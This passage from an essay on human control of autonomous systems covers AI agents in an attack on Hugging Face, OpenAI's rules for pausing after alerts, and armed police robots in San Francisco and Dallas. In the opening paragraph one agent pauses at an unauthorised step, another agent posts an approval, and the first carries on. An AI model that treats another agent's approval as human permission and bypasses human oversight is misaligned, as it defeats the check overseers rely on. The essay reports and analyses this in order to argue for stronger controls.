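The approval also has to come from a person, and a rule requiring it is of little use if the software can't tell who is giving it. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent paused after noting that a step it was considering was unauthorised. Another agent then posted an approval, and the first carried on as if someone in charge had given permission.

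OpenAI now writes that AI companies must keep their systems under "meaningful human control", but it doesn't define the phrase. Under its new rules, staff are expected to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default in Sharkey's level 4, where the attack goes ahead if the operator does nothing in time. At the average rate of the Hugging Face attack, a system could still take about 180 more actions in those 30 minutes. OpenAI eventually wants software to shut down severe cases automatically. Reversibility supports this, because pausing a test by mistake wastes some time and computing power, but a person can decide later whether to restart it.

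Faster detection may be possible. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, and that this had let it alert the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That is much faster than twelve weeks, but it is the company's own account of a single case.

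### Armed police robots

In war, a soldier may usually attack an enemy fighter who poses no immediate threat, because the fighter belongs to the other side's forces. But the UN's 1990 principles on the use of force by law enforcement officials allow police to intentionally kill with firearms only when it is strictly unavoidable in order to protect life.

The weapons test should therefore be stricter for police. An army can give a munition a target profile, such as a type of tank, but no profile can establish that killing a particular person is unavoidable. That depends on what the person is doing at that moment and whether anything else would stop them. A man with a gun, for example, may be about to shoot or to put it down. An officer would have to choose the individual and make the decision immediately before using force, which rules out a weapon that searches for people on its own. Even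 Sharkey's level 3, where software selects the target and a person approves it, seems too weak.

On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police use remotely controlled robots to kill when lives were at imminent risk and officers had no better option. The police said they had no plans to put guns on the robots but might fit them with explosives. Only a few senior officers could authorise lethal use. A week later, after protests, the board banned lethal use for the time being and sent the question back to a committee.

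The San Francisco policy had a precedent in July 2016, when Dallas police used a bomb-disposal robot to deliver an explosive that killed a gunman who had shot dead five officers. Supporters of the policy could argue that in such a case a robot saves the lives of officers who would otherwise have to approach the gunman.

A remotely controlled robot can do well on the four elements, since an officer chooses the target and triggers the weapon. A better objection to the San Francisco policy than that a machine would make the decision is that the robot changes whether killing is necessary. If no officer is within the suspect's reach, police can't justify the killing as self-defence, and they may have time to negotiate or wait. They can still justify it if the suspect is about to kill someone else. An explosive also harms whoever is near the suspect, including people the robot's camera doesn't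 show.

UN human rights bodies have been more cautious about autonomy. In a 2016 report on how police should manage protests, two of the UN's independent experts, Maina Kiai and Christof Heyns, recommended banning autonomous weapons that require no meaningful human control. They also recommended that police use remotely controlled force only with the greatest caution. In 2018 the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, said that states should not develop or use autonomous weapons, in war or in peace, unless it has been established that their use respects the right to life. This could permit some autonomous weapons, but it puts the burden of proof on the states that want them.

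The case for speed is strongest in a hostage crisis, where a gunman may give police less than a second to react. Even here, the distinction between reversible and irreversible actions works fairly well. A robot could move between the gunman and the hostage without waiting for permission, because an officer can order it back if the move was a mistake. It would need permission to fire, because nobody can undo a shot.
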